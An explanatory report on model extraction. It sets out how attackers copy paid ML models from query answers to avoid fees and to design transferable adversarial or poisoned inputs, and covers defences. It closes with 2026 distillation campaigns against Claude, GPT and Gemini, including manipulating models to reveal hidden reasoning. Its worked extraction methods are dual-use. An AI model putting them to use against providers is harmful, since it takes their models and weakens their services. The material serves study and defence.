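# Stolen surrogate models: avoiding usage fees and attacking the original model

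## Paid prediction services, surrogate models and why errors carry over

A surrogate model is a machine-learning model that someone builds to stand in for another model they can use but cannot look inside. The target model usually runs on a company's servers, and customers pay for each query they send it over the internet. A customer who collects enough of its answers can use them to train a copy, which researchers call model extraction or model stealing. Researchers have worked on it in earnest since 2016, when they first copied models on the Amazon and BigML prediction services to show that a customer could avoid the charge per query. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber, 2023) surveyed more than 100 papers on attacks and defences.

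Someone with a copy of a model can stop paying to use the original. They can also search for inputs that make the copy fail, then try those inputs on the original. This attack works only because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

### What a query costs and what it returns

In 2016 Google and Amazon trained models on datasets that customers uploaded, but kept the finished models on their own machines. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) says that such providers earned their money mainly by charging for queries. Per-usage pricing is still common. Google Cloud's *Cloud Vision pricing* page lists a fee of $1.50 per 1,000 images for labelling their contents, after a free first 1,000 each month. Language model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*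 page lists $8 per million tokens that a customer sends and $40 per million that the model writes.

Anyone who wants to copy a model therefore has a query budget, which is the number of requests they can make given the price and the risk that the provider notices. Querying an image classifier may not cost much. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, trained copies on about 130,000 answers from a large classifier, and that many labels would cost about $194 at Google's list price. Text costs more. A million answers of a thousand tokens each from Claude Fable 5.2 would cost $40,000 for the output alone.

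How much an attacker learns from each request depends on the form of the answer. A classifier returns at least a label, such as "fox". Many services also return a confidence value, the probability that the model assigns to that label, and some return the values for every possible label. If two images are both labelled "fox", one with a confidence of 0.99 and the other with 0.51, the attacker can tell that the second is close to the boundary where the model would change its answer. Logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities, reveal even more. A search engine or recommender returns a ranking, which shows that one item scored higher than another but not by how much.

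Explanations of a model's decisions can also help an attacker copy it. Some lenders' systems, for instance, could tell a rejected applicant which small changes would have led to approval. Aïvodji, Bolot and Gambs (2020), in *Model extraction from counterfactual explanations*, used such explanations to build copies with few queries. Each explanation gives the attacker a second example that is close to the first but on the other side of the decision boundary.

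Providers can return less detail with each prediction, but this offers limited protection against copying. When Jagielski and colleagues cut the target model's answers from 1,000 probabilities to the top five, the accuracy of their copies changed by less than 0.3 percentage points.

### Surrogates and shadow models

The terminology is inconsistent. Oliynyk and colleagues found papers that call the copy a substitute, knockoff, copycat, student or clone, and the original a victim, oracle, mentor or secret model. This report uses "surrogate" for the copy and "target" for the original, though one distinction among surrogates is important.

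The builder of an extracted surrogate chooses inputs, sends them to the target service and trains a local model to reproduce the answers. Training one model on another's outputs is called distillation. It is a routine way to make a smaller model from a larger one, and extraction often amounts to distillation without the owner's consent. A surrogate can also be trained independently, using separate data for the same task, such as a different set of spam and ordinary email. This requires no queries to the target, so the provider's logs contain no record of it, and raising prices or limiting queries doesn't prevent it.

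Shadow models serve a different purpose. Shokri and colleagues invented them for membership inference, which means working out whether a particular record, say one patient's hospital file, was in the target's training data. Models often respond differently to records they were trained on than to new ones, but an outsider doesn't know which records are which, so cannot learn to spot the difference from the target alone. The researchers therefore trained their own shadow models on the same commercial platform as the target, using similar data that did not overlap with the target's. They gave these models both records from their training data and new ones, labelled each output "in" or "out", and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. On models that Google's and Amazon's services had built from 10,000 retail records, the classifier reached median accuracies of 94% and 74% respectively.

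A surrogate imitates the target's behaviour, while a shadow model repeats the target's training under known conditions. Repeating the training takes more compute as models grow. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) did it for language models of up to 1 billion parameters in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, and found that the membership inference attack worked, but weakly. Its AUC, the chance that it ranks a training record above one that wasn't in the training data, stayed below 0.7 in practical settings; guessing would score 0.5. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) adapts the method so that a privacy audit needs only a few shadow models.

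Some writers also call surrogate models shadow models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the official taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, defines a shadow model much as Shokri and colleagues do, but it also uses the term for an ordinary surrogate, a copy of the security company Proofpoint's email filter.

### Copying for use and copying for attack

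What counts as a good copy depends on what its owner wants from it. Jagielski and colleagues separate two measures. Write S(x) for the surrogate's answer to an input x, and T(x) for the target's:

- accuracy is the share of inputs on which S(x) is the correct answer;
- fidelity is the share of inputs on which S(x) = T(x), whether or not T(x) is correct.

A surrogate's accuracy, the share of inputs it gets right, can differ from its fidelity, the share on which it agrees with the target. Suppose the target and surrogate each get 90 of 100 inputs right but make their errors on different inputs. They then disagree on 20 inputs, so the surrogate has 90% accuracy but only 80% fidelity.

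Someone who steals a model to avoid usage fees wants an accurate copy, and one that corrects the target's mistakes is better than the original. A fairly accurate copy can require few queries. Jagielski and colleagues copied a target that had 95.75% accuracy on a standard set of small photographs in ten categories. Using 250 queries and a stock of unlabelled images, they trained a copy that reached about 88%, and with 4,000 queries about 93%. Without the unlabelled images, 4,000 queries yielded 86.5%.

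An attacker cares about fidelity because the copy needs to reproduce the target's mistakes, but copies can match the target only so closely. Jagielski and colleagues gave an imaginary attacker every advantage, including the exact training set, and trained copies of a model that classified pictures of clothing. The copies agreed with the target on about 93.4% of ordinary test images. The remaining disagreement came from chance in training, such as the random starting values and the order of the examples. Fixing both raised agreement only to 93.7%, since the graphics processors also add small variations. On images altered to fool the target, agreement fell to 67%.

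*Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites evidence that knowing the target's architecture, the layout of its layers and connections, raises fidelity, though an attacker can copy the model without it. Jagielski and colleagues copied a small two-layer network without training, by calculating its weights directly from its outputs. The copy behaves identically on every input, but the attack needed logits at very high numerical precision, which few services have reason to provide.

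The 67% figure comes from altered images that were designed to fool the target and then shown to the surrogate. An attacker does the reverse, designing images against the surrogate in the hope that they also fool the target. This can work even if the two models don't agree everywhere, so the figure is less discouraging for the attacker than it looks.

### Evasion and poisoning

Attacks of this sort fall into two families according to when they happen. In an evasion attack, the attacker changes the input to a model that has already been trained, for example by altering a few pixels in a photograph or adding harmless instructions to a malicious program. An input altered so that the model gets it wrong is called an adversarial example.

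In data poisoning, an attacker adds or alters examples in a model's training data before the model is trained or retrained. The resulting model may be unreliable for everyone, or it may fail only on a few inputs that the attacker picked. Services that keep training on data from their users are especially vulnerable. Vassilev and colleagues describe spammers who sent millions of emails to try to mistrain Gmail's filter so that later messages would get through.

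A surrogate can help an attacker design both adversarial examples and poisoned training examples, but poisoning is the more demanding use. An attacker designs an adversarial example by adjusting an input and checking how a fixed model scores it. For a poisoned example, the attacker also has to work out how the model would change after training on it, and then adjust the example again. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) treats poisoning as one optimisation problem nested inside another.

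### How an error carries over

Transfer is the tendency of an attack designed on one model to work on another. A filter with two measurements is enough to show the mechanism. Call the measurements x₁ and x₂, and suppose that the target flags an input when

2x₁ + x₂ − 3

is positive. The attacker cannot see this formula. The attacker has a surrogate, which is close but not the same, and which flags an input when

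1.8x₁ + 1.2x₂ − 3

is positive. The input to be smuggled past the filter sits at (1.5, 0.8), and both models flag it.

The quickest way to lower the surrogate's score is to move against its weights, by subtracting some multiple of (1.8, 1.2) from the input. The attacker tries a multiple of 0.15 and then one of 0.2:

| Step | Input after the step | Surrogate's score | Target's score |
|---|---|---|---|
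| none | (1.5, 0.8) | 0.66, flagged | 0.80, flagged |
| 0.15 | (1.23, 0.62) | −0.042, passes | 0.08, flagged |
| 0.2 | (1.14, 0.56) | −0.276, passes | −0.16, passes |

The smaller step fools only the surrogate. The larger one fools both, although the attacker never consulted the target while choosing it.

This worked for two reasons. The first is that the two models' scores rise fastest in nearly the same direction. That direction, the gradient, is the pair of weights in these formulas, and the two gradients are about seven degrees apart. Moving against the surrogate's gradient therefore lowers the target's score too. If the surrogate's weights had been 1 and −2, moving along its gradient would not have changed the target's score, because 2 × 1 + 1 × (−2) = 0.

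The attacker also needed a margin, because the input gets past the surrogate at a step of about 0.141 but past the target only at about 0.167. Since the attacker can't see the target's boundary, it is sensible to make a larger change than the surrogate requires. Demontis and colleagues do this by looking for the altered input that the surrogate gets wrong with the greatest confidence, within a fixed limit on the size of the change. Earlier work had often looked for the smallest change that would work. However, a larger change is easier to notice.

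The same authors turned the point about slopes into a formula. For small changes a model's loss, the measure of how wrong it is, rises roughly in a straight line. If the attacker moves a distance ε along the surrogate's gradient, the target's loss rises by about

ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker who could see inside the target would move along the target's own gradient, and the cosine would be 1. The cosine is thus the fraction of a fully informed attack that survives the detour through a surrogate. In the toy example it is 0.99.

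The formula also shows that some targets are easier to attack whatever the surrogate, namely those with large gradients, whose scores change sharply when an input changes slightly. Demontis and colleagues found that simpler models often make better surrogates. A complex model picks up quirks of its training data, and an attack that exploits those quirks won't work on a model that lacks them. In one experiment, they trained targets on 5,900 images of handwritten eights and nines, and surrogates on 5,900 different ones, without querying the target. An attacker may therefore not need extraction to obtain a surrogate with suitable gradients.

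How often attacks transfer varies widely with the pair of models. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, measured this on handwritten digits before trying the approach on live services. They designed altered images on a logistic regression, one of the simplest classifiers. A support vector machine, which draws its boundaries by a different rule, misclassified 91% of them, and a decision tree 87%. A neural network was the hardest to fool, with error rates between 0.8% and 38% depending on which model the images were designed on. Some of that spread may reflect the size of the changes, since the attack designed on decision trees altered images about a tenth as much as the others did. The models were tiny by present standards, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for a modern service.

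### What a surrogate does not provide

An attacker can experiment on a surrogate without paying fees and without the provider seeing the trials. The attacker can also read the surrogate's weights, so they can compute gradients instead of guessing at them.

Extracting a surrogate model does not by itself give access to the target's training data. The surrogate learns from inputs its builder chose and the target's answers to them, and it does not store the original records. Finding out whether a given record was in the training data takes a separate attack, such as membership inference. Jagielski and colleagues note that a surrogate that closely matches the target's confidence values makes this attack easier.

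A surrogate also doesn't let an attacker change the target's training data. Vassilev and colleagues list querying a model and controlling its training data as separate capabilities, and they consider poisoning difficult in the real world because it requires control of the training data. An attacker who has designed poisoned examples on a surrogate must still get them into the target's training data.

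## Amazon and BigML: copying a model to avoid query charges

In 2015 Amazon began selling machine learning to companies that had data but few specialists. It charged 42 cents per hour of model building and 10 cents per 1,000 real-time predictions (SiliconANGLE, 2015). BigML, a smaller company, ran a similar service and also let customers sell each other access to their models. Google did the same, with a minimum charge of $0.50 per 1,000 queries.

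Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, copied models on Amazon and BigML with at most a few thousand queries each. They had trained the original models in their own accounts, and they copied them using only the ordinary query interface. They told the affected companies in February 2016. Each of the four copies below gave the same answer as its original on every input the researchers tested.

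| Service | Type of model | Dataset | Queries | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | logistic regression | handwritten digits | 650 | 70 |
| Amazon | logistic regression | Adult (predicts income) | 1,485 | 149 |
| BigML | decision tree | German Credit (predicts loan risk) | 1,150 | 631 |
| BigML | decision tree | Steak Survey (predicts how people like their steak) | 4,013 | 2,088 |

"Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs" described two ways in which copying a model could cost its owner or the service hosting it money. On BigML and Google, a model's owner could charge other customers for each query, and a customer who copied the model could stop paying. On Amazon and Google, customers could also copy models trained on their own data. If a service charges little for training and recovers the expense through prediction fees, it loses money on a customer who trains a model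 there, copies it and uses the copy for all later predictions.

How much a service loses when a customer trains a model, copies it and leaves depends on how the service divides its charges between training and queries. Amazon charged separately for building models, at 42 cents an hour. If that fee covered Amazon's expenses, a departing customer cost it only future profit.

### Solving for a logistic regression

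Amazon's classifier was a logistic regression. This type of model multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant, and converts the total into a probability. With d inputs, the total is

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

and the confidence value that the customer receives is

f = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Anyone who knows f can undo the conversion, because z = ln(f / (1 − f)). Each answer therefore gives one linear equation in the weights and the constant. There are d weights and one constant, so d + 1 answers determine the whole model, as long as none of the equations follows from the others. With two inputs, for example, three queries on one straight line would not be enough.

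Take a lender's model with two inputs, x₁ for income and x₂ for existing debt, both on a standardised scale. A customer sends three queries:

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Confidence returned | z | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | b = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.8455 | 1.7 | w₁ + b = 1.7 |
| (0, 1) | 0.4256 | −0.3 | w₂ + b = −0.3 |

Subtraction gives w₁ = 1.2 and w₂ = −0.8. The customer can now calculate, without paying for another query, that an applicant at (1, 2) has z = 0.1 and a 52.5% chance of approval. If the service had returned only "approve" or "reject", each query would have revealed only whether z was positive or negative.

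The number of training records doesn't affect the attack, because a model trained on a million records has no more weights than one trained on a hundred if both take the same inputs. Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on their own computers against models with two possible answers, and needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most.

A model that chooses among c classes has a separate set of weights for each, which makes c × (d + 1) unknowns. The digits dataset has 64 pixel values and ten classes, so copying the Amazon model took 10 × 65 = 650 queries, which cost 7 cents. These equations are no longer linear, so the attack solved them numerically, much as one would train a model. The same approach worked on a small neural network with 2,225 unknowns, though it took 11,125 queries for the copy to reach 99.96% agreement with the original on test data.

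Copying the Adult model cost 15 cents and took more investigation. Amazon sorted each numerical input, such as a person's age, into bins and gave each bin its own weight, but didn't tell the customer where the bins began and ended. The researchers found the boundaries by varying one input until the confidence value jumped. They also found that Amazon replaced missing inputs with zero, so they could supply one input at a time and get an equation with a single unknown.

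A copy can also reduce the number of queries needed for other attacks. An earlier method for reconstructing faces from a face-recognition model needed about 20,600 queries per person, or some 800,000 for all 40 people the model could recognise. Tramèr and colleagues copied the model with 41,216 queries and then reconstructed all 40 faces from the copy. A copy normally contains none of the target's training records, but they found an exception in kernel logistic regression, which stores training examples inside the model. By solving the model's equations, they recovered recognisable handwritten digits. No prediction service offered this type of model at the time.

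### Recovering a decision tree

BigML let owners charge only for decision trees. A decision tree puts an input through a series of tests, such as whether a loan exceeds a certain amount, until the input reaches an end point called a leaf. All inputs that reach the same leaf get the same label and confidence value. The equation method does not apply because the output changes abruptly between leaves, not smoothly.

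Tramèr and colleagues instead used the label and confidence value to recognise the leaf. BigML reported confidence to five decimal places, and only two of the 26 leaves in the German Credit tree had the same label and confidence.

Their toy example is a tree that sorts objects by size and colour. A red object of size 50 reaches a leaf. Changing its size to 0 or to 100 produces different answers, so the tree must split on size both below and above 50. Repeatedly halving the intervals between these sizes locates the splits at 40 and 60, and trying each colour shows which ones lead to the same leaf. The attacker now knows the complete rule for that leaf: red, and larger than 40 but no larger than 60. The queries that reached other leaves serve as starting points for finding the remaining rules. Extracting the German Credit tree this way took 1,722 queries.

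A faster version of the attack relied on BigML accepting incomplete inputs. If the tree reached a test whose input was blank, it stopped and returned a prediction for that point, so an entirely blank query returned the prediction at the top of the tree. The attacker then filled in one input at a time until the answer changed, which identified the input used by the top test. Repeating this down the tree cut the number of queries to 1,150.

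The Steak Survey tree was harder to copy because its 193 leaves had only 28 distinct combinations of label and confidence. The slower method missed many leaves and matched the target on 92% of test data, while the top-down method recovered the whole tree. The top-down method did not fully recover a spam-detection tree, which it matched on 99.7% of test data after 21,808 queries.

### When a copy pays for itself

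Tramèr and colleagues argued that anyone who wants more predictions than the attack requires has a reason to copy the model. For the German Credit tree, the attack requires 1,150 predictions. Their argument leaves out the cost of carrying out the attack and running the copy.

Suppose that the service charges p per query and that copying takes q queries. Let T be the fixed cost of making the copy, mostly somebody's working time, and c the cost of each prediction on the copy. Buying N predictions costs Np, while copying and then making N predictions costs qp + T + Nc. The two are equal at

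N* = (qp + T) / (p − c),

and copying saves money only beyond that number.

At Google's minimum of $0.50 per 1,000, the 1,485 queries of the Adult attack would have cost about $0.74. If T and c are both zero, N* is 1,485, just as the authors' argument implies. If T is $1,000, perhaps a few days of a programmer's time, N* is 1,000.74 / 0.0005, or about 2 million predictions. The results for other prices, with c still at zero, are:

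| Price per 1,000 predictions | Queries to copy | N* if T = $0 | N* if T = $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.10 (Amazon) | 1,485 | 1,485 | about 10 million |
| $0.50 (Google's minimum) | 1,485 | 1,485 | about 2 million |
| $5 (BigML's minimum fee, for customers on its dearest plan) | 1,150 | 1,150 | about 201,000 |

So the fixed cost matters far more than the query bill. Whether 2 million predictions is a lot depends on the customer. *Amazon Fraud Detector pricing*, from Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses the example of an online merchant that makes 1,000 predictions a day. That merchant would need five and a half years to reach 2 million. Amazon's own developers made more than 50 billion predictions a week, according to AWS's *Amazon Web Services Announces Amazon Machine Learning* (2015), and would have reached 2 million in about 24 seconds.

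T also falls when the attack is repeated. Tramèr and colleagues published their code, and a person who has copied one model on a service can copy the next with less effort. But a copy that costs as much to run as the service charges saves no money, even if it was cheap to make.

### Rounding and withholding confidence values

Both attacks rely on precise confidence values, so the obvious defence is to make those values less precise. Rounding the three answers in the lender example to two decimals gives 0.62, 0.85 and 0.43. Solving with the rounded values gives weights of about 1.25 and −0.77 and a constant of 0.49, instead of 1.2, −0.8 and 0.5. The copy will then disagree with the original about some applicants near the boundary.

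Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding confidence scores to four or five decimals did nothing to protect a logistic regression. Rounding to two or three weakened the attack, but it still worked far better than one that used only labels. Rounding protected decision trees better because it makes different leaves look alike. For most of the trees, rounding to three or four decimals severely hampered the attack, but two remained just as easy to copy until the scores were rounded to two.

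A service could also withhold confidence values and return only labels. An attacker then has to look for inputs close to the boundary, where the label flips, and fit a model to them. Lowd and Meek published a method for doing this with two-class linear models in 2005. It needed about 2,050 queries on average, some 50 times as many as solving equations. For models with more classes, the attack retrained a copy over several rounds, each time querying the inputs about which the copy was least certain. This took up to 100 times as many queries as solving equations, or 65,000 for the digits model.

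This adds little to the attacker's expenses, since 65,000 queries at $0.50 per 1,000 cost $32.50. With T at $1,000, N* rises from about 2.00 million to 2.07 million. Withholding confidence values mainly deters attackers whose fixed costs are close to zero, for whom N* rises from 650 to 65,000. It also makes attackers send far more suspicious traffic, which the provider could notice. But honest customers lose information that some of them need. A bank, for example, may want to treat a 51% risk differently from a 99% one.

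Neural networks were harder to copy. Using only labels, the attack took an average of 108,200 queries per network to reach about 99% agreement with the original. The researchers doubted that making even more queries would leave the attacker any better off than an honest customer.

### Puzzles and watermarks

Another defence leaves the answers intact but makes them slower to obtain. In *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work*, Dziedzic, Lu and colleagues (2022) had the service send the customer's computer a puzzle before releasing each prediction. The puzzle comes from HashCash, a system originally built to defend against floods of unwanted traffic. The computer has to find a string of characters that a standard scrambling function turns into a number starting with a certain count of zeros. Each additional zero doubles the expected work, but the service can check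 a solution with a single calculation.

The difficulty depends on how much a customer seems to be learning about the model. To estimate this, the service trains 50 or 250 models on its own data and has them vote on each query. If they disagree, the answer reveals more about the training data. The service adds up how much its answers have revealed to each customer and compares the total with what it would expect for an ordinary customer.

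Dziedzic and colleagues tested this defence on a classifier of small photographs in ten categories. For an ordinary user, 9,000 queries took 182 seconds instead of 148. For an attacker who sent unrelated photographs, the time rose from 148 seconds to 23,921, more than six and a half hours. But an attacker with unlabelled photographs of the right kind waited only 163 seconds instead of 132, and ended up with a copy that was 91.7% accurate. The defence mainly slows unusual queries, which an attacker with suitable data doesn't need to send. The researchers did not test it against equation solving, which uses so few queries that the total delay may remain small.

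With a watermark, the owner instead builds a secret pattern into the model or its answers, such as unusual outputs for a few chosen inputs, expecting a copy to inherit it. If a rival later sells a suspiciously similar model, the owner can query it and look for the pattern. As Dziedzic and colleagues point out, the owner needs access to the suspected copy, and by then the theft has already happened. A watermark may help against a thief who resells the model, but it does little against one who runs the copy in-house to save on fees or uses it privately to prepare attacks on the original.

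### Counting the attacker's data

The break-even formula compares copying a model with continuing to pay for it, but an attacker could also build a model from scratch. Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) concluded in *Beyond Labeling Oracles* that copying is often no cheaper than building from scratch, because published attacks assume that the attacker already has data like the target's.

The paper's example is CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs that many extraction papers use. Paying people to label all 60,000 images would cost about $2,000 through Google or $2,400 through Amazon. The paper treats the images as free because anyone can collect similar ones online. An attacker without real images can generate artificial ones, but the method the paper examines needs 20 million queries. This would be cheaper than paying Amazon for labels only if each query cost less than $0.00012.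 At Google's 2016 minimum price, the attack would cost $10,000.

An attacker with 3,000 real images, by contrast, could pay up to $0.80 per query and still break even. That figure somewhat overstates what the attacker could afford to pay. In Shafran and colleagues' own experiments, querying the target with a tenth of its training images produced a copy with 79.2% accuracy, against 95.5% for the target. Using half of the images raised the copy's accuracy to 92.1%. Jagielski and colleagues got much better results with 4,000 queries, but they also had a stock of unlabelled images of the right kind.

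Shafran and colleagues then tested what the target's answers contribute by training copies on the target's full probabilities, on its labels alone, and on the correct labels from the original dataset. All three reached nearly the same accuracy, and equally fast. The target had served as a "labeling oracle", a source of labels that the attacker might have bought elsewhere. Adding queries on unrelated or artificial images greatly helped an attacker who had 1% of the training data, but raised accuracy by at most 1.4% for an attacker who had half of it.

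Another experiment used a target altered to give plausible but wrong answers to inputs unlike its training data. The attacker's extra queries then did little to improve the copies and made some of them worse.

The evidence that the attacker's own data matters most is strong, but the doubt about labelling costs is less convincing at the prices in the authors' own example. Amazon's human labels cost $0.04 each, 80 times as much as a prediction at Google's 2016 minimum price. A service that already sells good predictions for a task is therefore a very cheap source of labels. The authors also expect copying to be worthwhile for medical data, where labels are expensive. Human labelling has also changed. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amazon closed Mechanical Turk, its marketplace for small paid tasks, to new customers on July 30, 2026, and now directs companies to a newer labelling service.

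The attack on logistic regression still works, because it needs no realistic data. Shafran and colleagues explain why with a classifier whose boundary is a straight line. Two points determine the line, whether or not they resemble real inputs. If the boundary bends outside the region of real inputs, the attacker needs at least six points, and at least ten if there are more bends. A logistic regression follows one formula everywhere, so a nonsensical query, such as an applicant with zero income and zero debt, is as informative as a real one. A large neural network can behave quite differently on nonsensical queries than on real ones.

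A customer who wants to avoid the fees is also better placed than the attacker in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*. The customer already has the right kind of data, the inputs for which they have been buying predictions, and has paid for those predictions in the normal course of business. For them q may cost nothing extra, which leaves T and c.

### What became of the services

Google shut down its Prediction API on April 30, 2018. Google Cloud set January 31, 2025 as the end date for a later service, AI Platform Prediction, and told customers to move to its current service, Vertex AI. Amazon Machine Learning accepts no new users, according to AWS's *What is Amazon Machine Learning?*, and Amazon has stopped updating it.

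Its replacement, SageMaker AI, bills real-time prediction by the hour of rented machine time, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI pricing*. Running a copy also requires a machine, so p and c are nearly the same and the break-even point is too far off to reach. BigML is still in business, but its *Machine Learning for Everyone* advertises subscriptions with unlimited tasks, and customers can build the models into their own software. Customers of either company therefore have little reason left to copy their own models.

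Some services still charge per prediction. AWS's published prices for Fraud Detector go down to $0.0003 per prediction for customers who make more than 100 million predictions a month. At that volume the bill exceeds $30,000 a month, so a copy that cost $1,000 to make would pay for itself within a day or so. Bills this large are now more typical of language models, which are also much more expensive to copy.

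### Extraction costs in 2025 and 2026

Attackers can copy simple models with even fewer queries when a service offers counterfactual explanations, such as the smallest change that would have got a rejected applicant approved. Otto, Kurtz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Linear Model Extraction via Factual and Counterfactual Queries* that one such explanation can reveal the entire boundary of a linear model, including a logistic regression, however many inputs it has.

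In the lender example, the boundary is the line 1.2x₁ − 0.8x₂ + 0.5 = 0. For an applicant at (0, 0), the service returns (−0.288, 0.192) as the nearest point with the opposite decision. The shortest path to a line meets it at a right angle, so the step from (0, 0) to the returned point gives the ratio of the weights, 3 to −2. The returned point lies on the line, which gives the constant. The attacker learns every decision the model will make, though not its confidence values, from one query instead of three.

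This works if the service measures the size of a change by ordinary straight-line distance or another smooth measure. If it instead adds up the changes to each input, Otto and colleagues show that d + 1 explanations are enough. Some services might recommend a slightly larger change than necessary, so that the decision survives small errors in the data. The attacker then also needs ordinary queries, with at most one explanation and one query if the distance measure is smooth, and at most d + 1 of each if it is not. The proofs assume exact explanations and inputs that can take any value, and a real lender's form would not perfectly meet either condition. The result still matters to banks, which often use linear models because regulators want decisions they can follow.

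Decision trees can be copied in the same way. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes 2025 work by Khouna and colleagues that uses counterfactual explanations to recover a model exactly. They judge an attack by how many more queries it needs than would an ideal attacker who already knew the target model.

For neural networks, the cost of queries is still the main obstacle. *Stabilizing Data-Free Model Extraction* (2025) studies attackers who have no real data and receive only labels, and notes that an attack becomes unprofitable if it needs too many queries. Attackers can reduce the total by choosing each round of queries based on earlier answers, according to *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025), but it is hard to say by how much. *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) found that researchers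 use different tasks, model designs and sets of queries to test attacks on image classifiers, and proposed the first framework for comparing such attacks.

Defenders have begun trying to waste the attacker's query budget. *Let Them Steal* (2026) describes a defence for language models in which the provider tries to control which part of the model's knowledge each query reveals, without blocking or slowing the queries. It does this so that the attacker uses up the budget on answers that bring the copy no closer to the original.

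## Claude, GPT and Gemini: large-scale copying of language models

In 2016 researchers copied Amazon's classifiers by solving equations for their weights. Claude, GPT and Gemini have far too many weights for that, and they return text instead of precise confidence values, so people copy them by collecting the text and training another model on it. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and three US agencies accused Chinese AI companies of doing this on a very large scale.

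The copier usually starts with a language model of its own, the student, which can already write fluently. The target is the teacher. Suppose the teacher answers a prompt x with the tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ. The copier adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −[ln p(y₁ | x) + ln p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + ln p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the student gives to each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. L is small when the student would probably have written the same answer. Engineers call this supervised fine-tuning.

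Answers make better training material when they include the working. If the teacher multiplies 17 by 24 and returns only 408, the student has one number to imitate. If the teacher also writes that 17 × 20 = 340, that 17 × 4 = 68 and that the sum is 408, the student can learn a procedure that works for other numbers. Current models write out long working, called reasoning traces or chains of thought, before answering hard questions.

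Providers now hide most of this text. *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, from the AI newsletter Interconnects, recalls that OpenAI accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of accessing hidden traces around the release of its R1 model. It also suggests that fear of distillation led Google to stop showing users Gemini's reasoning.

The copier can also use the teacher to score the student's answers in reinforcement learning. The student writes its own answers, and the score for each one determines which kind of answer it will give more often.

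The resulting student is a less exact copy than the surrogates of 2016. It may imitate how the teacher writes code and little else, and it may have learned from several teachers at once.

### The accusations of 2026

On February 12, 2026, OpenAI told US lawmakers in a memo that DeepSeek was using distillation to "free-ride" on American models, according to The Deep View's *OpenAI, Google sound alarm on model cloning* (2026). On February 23, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude, each consisting of a prompt and its answer.

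DeepSeek's part was small. Anthropic said DeepSeek had asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, to grade work against set criteria, and to rewrite politically sensitive questions in a form that Chinese censors would accept. Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models, and MiniMax mostly collected Claude's outputs on programming and tool use. Anthropic caught MiniMax while its campaign was still running. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

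In a June 10 letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, the e-commerce group that develops the Qwen models (eWeek, *Anthropic Accuses Alibaba of Extracting 28M Claude Responses*). *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports the letter's figure of more than 28.8 million exchanges between April 22 and June 5. In September, Anthropic published a much larger count in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

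| Company accused | Period or date of disclosure | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | disclosed February 2026 | over 150,000 |
| Moonshot AI | disclosed February 2026 | over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | disclosed February 2026 | over 13 million |
| Alibaba | April 22 to June 5, 2026 | over 28.8 million |
| Alibaba | May to July 2026 | over 151 million |

The two Alibaba counts overlap, so adding them would count some exchanges twice. They are compatible if traffic after June 5 averaged about 2.2 million exchanges a day, which is below the peak of nearly 3 million that Anthropic reported.

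On September 8, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint warning, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI (also known as Zhipu) of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. They said that the Chinese government probably knew about the extraction, and that distillation was the core of the companies' development strategy.

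On September 30, OpenAI described a distillation campaign against its own models. *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reported that the company first noticed the activity on July 1. On July 24 and 25 it saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users, and by July 28, when it stopped the campaign, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The operators wanted the models' hidden reasoning. According to OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, they manipulated the models into reproducing that reasoning in readable form, without breaking its encryption. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot and said it was unclear whether the rest was connected.

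### Who pays for the queries

Metered customers pay for every token, while subscribers pay a fixed monthly fee for use up to a limit. Providers set that fee expecting most subscribers to use much less than the limit, so a team that shares one subscription and uses it all day gets far more than it pays for. The NSA, CISA and the FBI reported that Chinese companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.

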